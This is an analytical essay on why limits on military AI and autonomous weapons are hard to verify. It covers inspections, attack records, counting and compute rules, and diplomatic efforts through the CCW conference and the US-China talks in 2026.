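Fujimoto and Benz argue that each country should want its adversaries' forces to stay under human control, even if it doesn't trust the humans in charge, because a machine that optimizes for military goals without compassion could be worse. A government that accepted this argument might offer something in return for that control, such as keeping its own forces under human control too.

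### Why limits on AI are hard to check

The most basic difficulty is that a military can run the same drone with or without human approval by changing a software setting. Inspectors can't tell from satellite photographs, or by taking the drone apart, which setting the military will use in battle.

Inspectors faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles and solved it. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built equipment to tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors didn't have to rely on the owner's word. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI model. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside these models, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

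The speed of cheating makes this worse. A country would need years to secretly build a thousand more long-range missiles, which would give its rival time to notice and respond, but it could remove human approval from ten thousand drones overnight with a software update. As in the repeated game between two rivals, restraint is harder to sustain when detection is slow, and a government might never detect this change.

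### Keeping records of each attack

One answer is to make weapons record who approved each attack and when. An article in The Cove suggests something similar for Australian units, in which a review of each AI-recommended strike would name the model, its confidence level, what people checked and whether the training data was suspect. A system could also seal each record cryptographically so that any later change would leave a trace.

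Sealed records cannot show that none are missing. A military could run some drones with recording switched off, or lose the drones whose records would embarrass it. A record can show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer thought about it. And no government would hand a rival its targeting records during a war, because they would reveal what its spies and sensors can see.

Records would be more useful for domestic oversight and after accidents. Congress could use them to find out how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes, which the Pentagon apparently cannot do now. A government that had hit the wrong ship could release a single record to support its claim that the attack was an error. Germany had no such record to release after the *Athenia* sank, and it denied responsibility for years.

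### Inspecting weapons and software

Inspections can be effective against ordinary cheating. Suppose a country has 1,000 drones and has secretly removed the human-approval requirement from 50 of them. If inspectors examined 50 drones at random and always recognized a changed setting, they would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone.

Inspectors might miss a mode that software hides until it receives a particular command. Even if nothing were hidden, their findings would be valid only until the next update. Inspectors could ask for hardware that shows evidence of any new software, and Fujimoto and Benz recommend research on safeguards that resist tampering. But armies in Ukraine constantly update their drones to get around new kinds of jamming, and an army that could not do so would soon lose its drones.

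Inspections also expose secrets. An inspector who can read a drone's software well enough to find a hidden mode can probably also find a way to fool or jam it. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this objection, which critics have long made about arms control in general. They list model weights, code, training data and records as things states might negotiate over, and propose methods that would let countries share some information about a system while protecting the rest. These methods are still mostly at the research stage.

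### Limiting numbers or targets

Governments could avoid the software problem by counting drones instead of checking their settings. The 1991 START nuclear arms treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and counted that number regardless of how many a particular missile carried. An AI treaty could likewise count every drone able to attack by itself as autonomous, even if its owner promises to keep a pilot in charge.

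A counting rule would work best for large weapons such as uncrewed warships and long-range aircraft, which satellites can find and few factories can build. It would miss most small drones. Ukraine builds them by the million, partly from civilian parts, and a workshop that makes camera drones can make armed ones. Militaries would strongly resist the rule because it would also restrict piloted drones, which they want to keep. Limiting the number of weapons also would not restrict what each permitted weapon attacks.

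Limits on targets would deal with that, and other countries could partly check compliance from the results of attacks. If a country had promised that its autonomous weapons would attack only vehicles, its enemies would notice if soldiers were dying in open fields. They would still not know whether a person had chosen those soldiers as targets, since a piloted drone leaves the same evidence. The country could therefore break the rule and claim that its pilots had chosen every target.

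### Tracking computing hardware

Computers are easier to count than software. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and a data center that uses as much electricity as a city. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They think limiting civilian AI this way would be too contentious, and expect computing power to be more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally. They present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

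Monitoring computing hardware would miss the weapons closest to use. Software that recognizes a tank can run on a small chip inside the drone, and developers can train it on equipment that many universities own. A fixed limit on computing power would also become less restrictive as methods improved. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an ability that requires eight times the limit today would fall within it after three years.

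Monitoring only military projects would leave an even larger gap, because armed forces now buy or adapt models that companies trained for ordinary customers. A country could obey a strict limit on military training and still use the most capable civilian model in its headquarters. Hardware tracking is much better suited to an agreement on how fast anyone develops frontier models, civilian or military. Its supporters would have to persuade companies and governments to accept the monitoring that Fujimoto and Benz tried to avoid.

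### What could work without full verification

None of these methods could prove that a rival is keeping people in charge of its weapons. An agreement can still be worth having if nobody gains much by cheating, as with blinding lasers, or if it mainly helps both sides avoid accidents.

Fujimoto and Benz accept that the time may not be right for formal limits on military AI, and in the meantime point to confidence-building measures, which lower risk through openness rather than arms cuts. Governments might announce large exercises with autonomous ships, exchange their rules for testing weapons, or agree on how an uncrewed boat should behave when it meets a foreign one. These steps require much less trust than formal limits, but they would also do much less to stop a race, because a country could take all of them and still field weapons as fast as it liked.

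The paper's main recommendation is that AI researchers should help lead this work, as physicists did with nuclear weapons. It mentions the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control. Diplomats need researchers to tell them whether a proposed check would work, but researchers can supply only the technical tools. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The two governments had decades of experience inspecting missiles, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain why they let it lapse.

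### Declarations and summits

The least demanding agreements are non-binding declarations. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agreed that senior officials should oversee important military uses of AI, that testing should be rigorous, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States left that out of the text other countries endorsed in November 2023.

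A separate series of summits on the responsible use of military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's statement. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries including the United States backed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a list of 20 principles. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

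The principles were modest. They affirmed that people remain responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged countries to test systems and share information about how they oversee them. The Dutch defense minister told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be more restricted than their adversaries. That explanation is incomplete, because signing would not have required any country to give up a weapon. Some governments may have objected to international rules on AI in general.

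The United States also changed how it votes on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved resolutions on them by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States supported the first two but joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in opposing the third. The resolutions are not binding, so the change matters mainly as evidence of what Washington would accept in a treaty.

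### The weapons convention in November 2026

Governments had a chance to begin negotiating such a treaty at the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. The convention has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

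Løvold, who favors a treaty, gives the most detailed public account of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Most states then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but American and Russian objections gradually weakened the text. By Friday night the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., states were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

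Under the final text, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after that, again by unanimous consent, whether it should be binding. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations. Its president repeated the case for human control to the UN Security Council on November 24.

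The outcome has some value because the experts now have a clearer task. But a group that cannot agree to use the word "negotiate" is unlikely to produce strict limits in two years. The consensus rule is only part of the reason, since the ban on blinding lasers passed under the same rule in 1995, when the major powers were willing to give up the weapon.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the existing talks. Campaigners took that route with antipersonnel landmines, and most countries joined the 1997 ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave. A similar treaty could make autonomous weapons less acceptable and might influence manufacturers in the countries that joined. It would not restrain the states whose rivalry causes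 most of the concern, and some members might abandon it once they felt threatened.

### Talks between the United States and China

The clearest agreement between the two main rivals came in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts, but they did not agree on a way to verify it. The commitment is still useful because it sets a simple limit where a mistake would be worst, and neither country has an obvious reason to cheat.

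After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments said they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

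An incident channel could help with the kind of mistake that sank the *Athenia*. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese one by accident, an admiral could call Beijing and explain before anyone retaliated. The call would help only if Beijing believed the explanation, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI failures are hard to explain or to rule out in future. Beijing might also not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

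The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His words, as given in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different limits. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

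If Bessent's first version is right, the presidents ruled out a drone that selects a truck as its target by itself. His second version would rule out almost nothing, because no government has proposed letting AI start a war on its own, and a general who orders an invasion is involved in launching it even if machines choose every target afterwards.

Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His proposal covered AI in general, without mentioning military decisions or anything Trump had accepted. Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews'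 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained a week later how the understanding would work.

Bessent insisted in an interview that competition would not affect the agreement, and also said that American companies had to keep their technological lead. The two aims are compatible if the agreement covers only the decision to start a major operation. They would conflict if it required people to approve each attack, because that would slow the weapons in which the Pentagon wants to lead.

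### China's position and the doubts about it

China has called for limits on autonomous weapons since at least 2018, when it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of it.

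If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing. An engineer could exempt any drone by adding an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so China would give up little, as governments did when they banned blinding lasers. The proposal might still be worth accepting as a first step, because it would establish that some degree of autonomy is illegal, but it would not cover the drone swarms the Chinese military has been trying to buy.

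China's conduct in other talks gives further reason for doubt. It suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, so it might also suspend AI talks in the next dispute. It has also avoided inspections like those that American and Soviet officials eventually accepted, partly because a weaker military gains more from secrecy.

Chinese officials could make similar complaints about Washington. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI, but three years later it refused to sign a milder set of principles. Since the declaration, it has also voted against a resolution it had twice supported and announced that it wants a "decisive and enduring" advantage over every adversary. Neither government can verify the other's promises about human control, and each can find reasons in the other's record to distrust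 them.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing there, which would at least force their officials to decide whether it covers individual attacks or only the order to begin a war.
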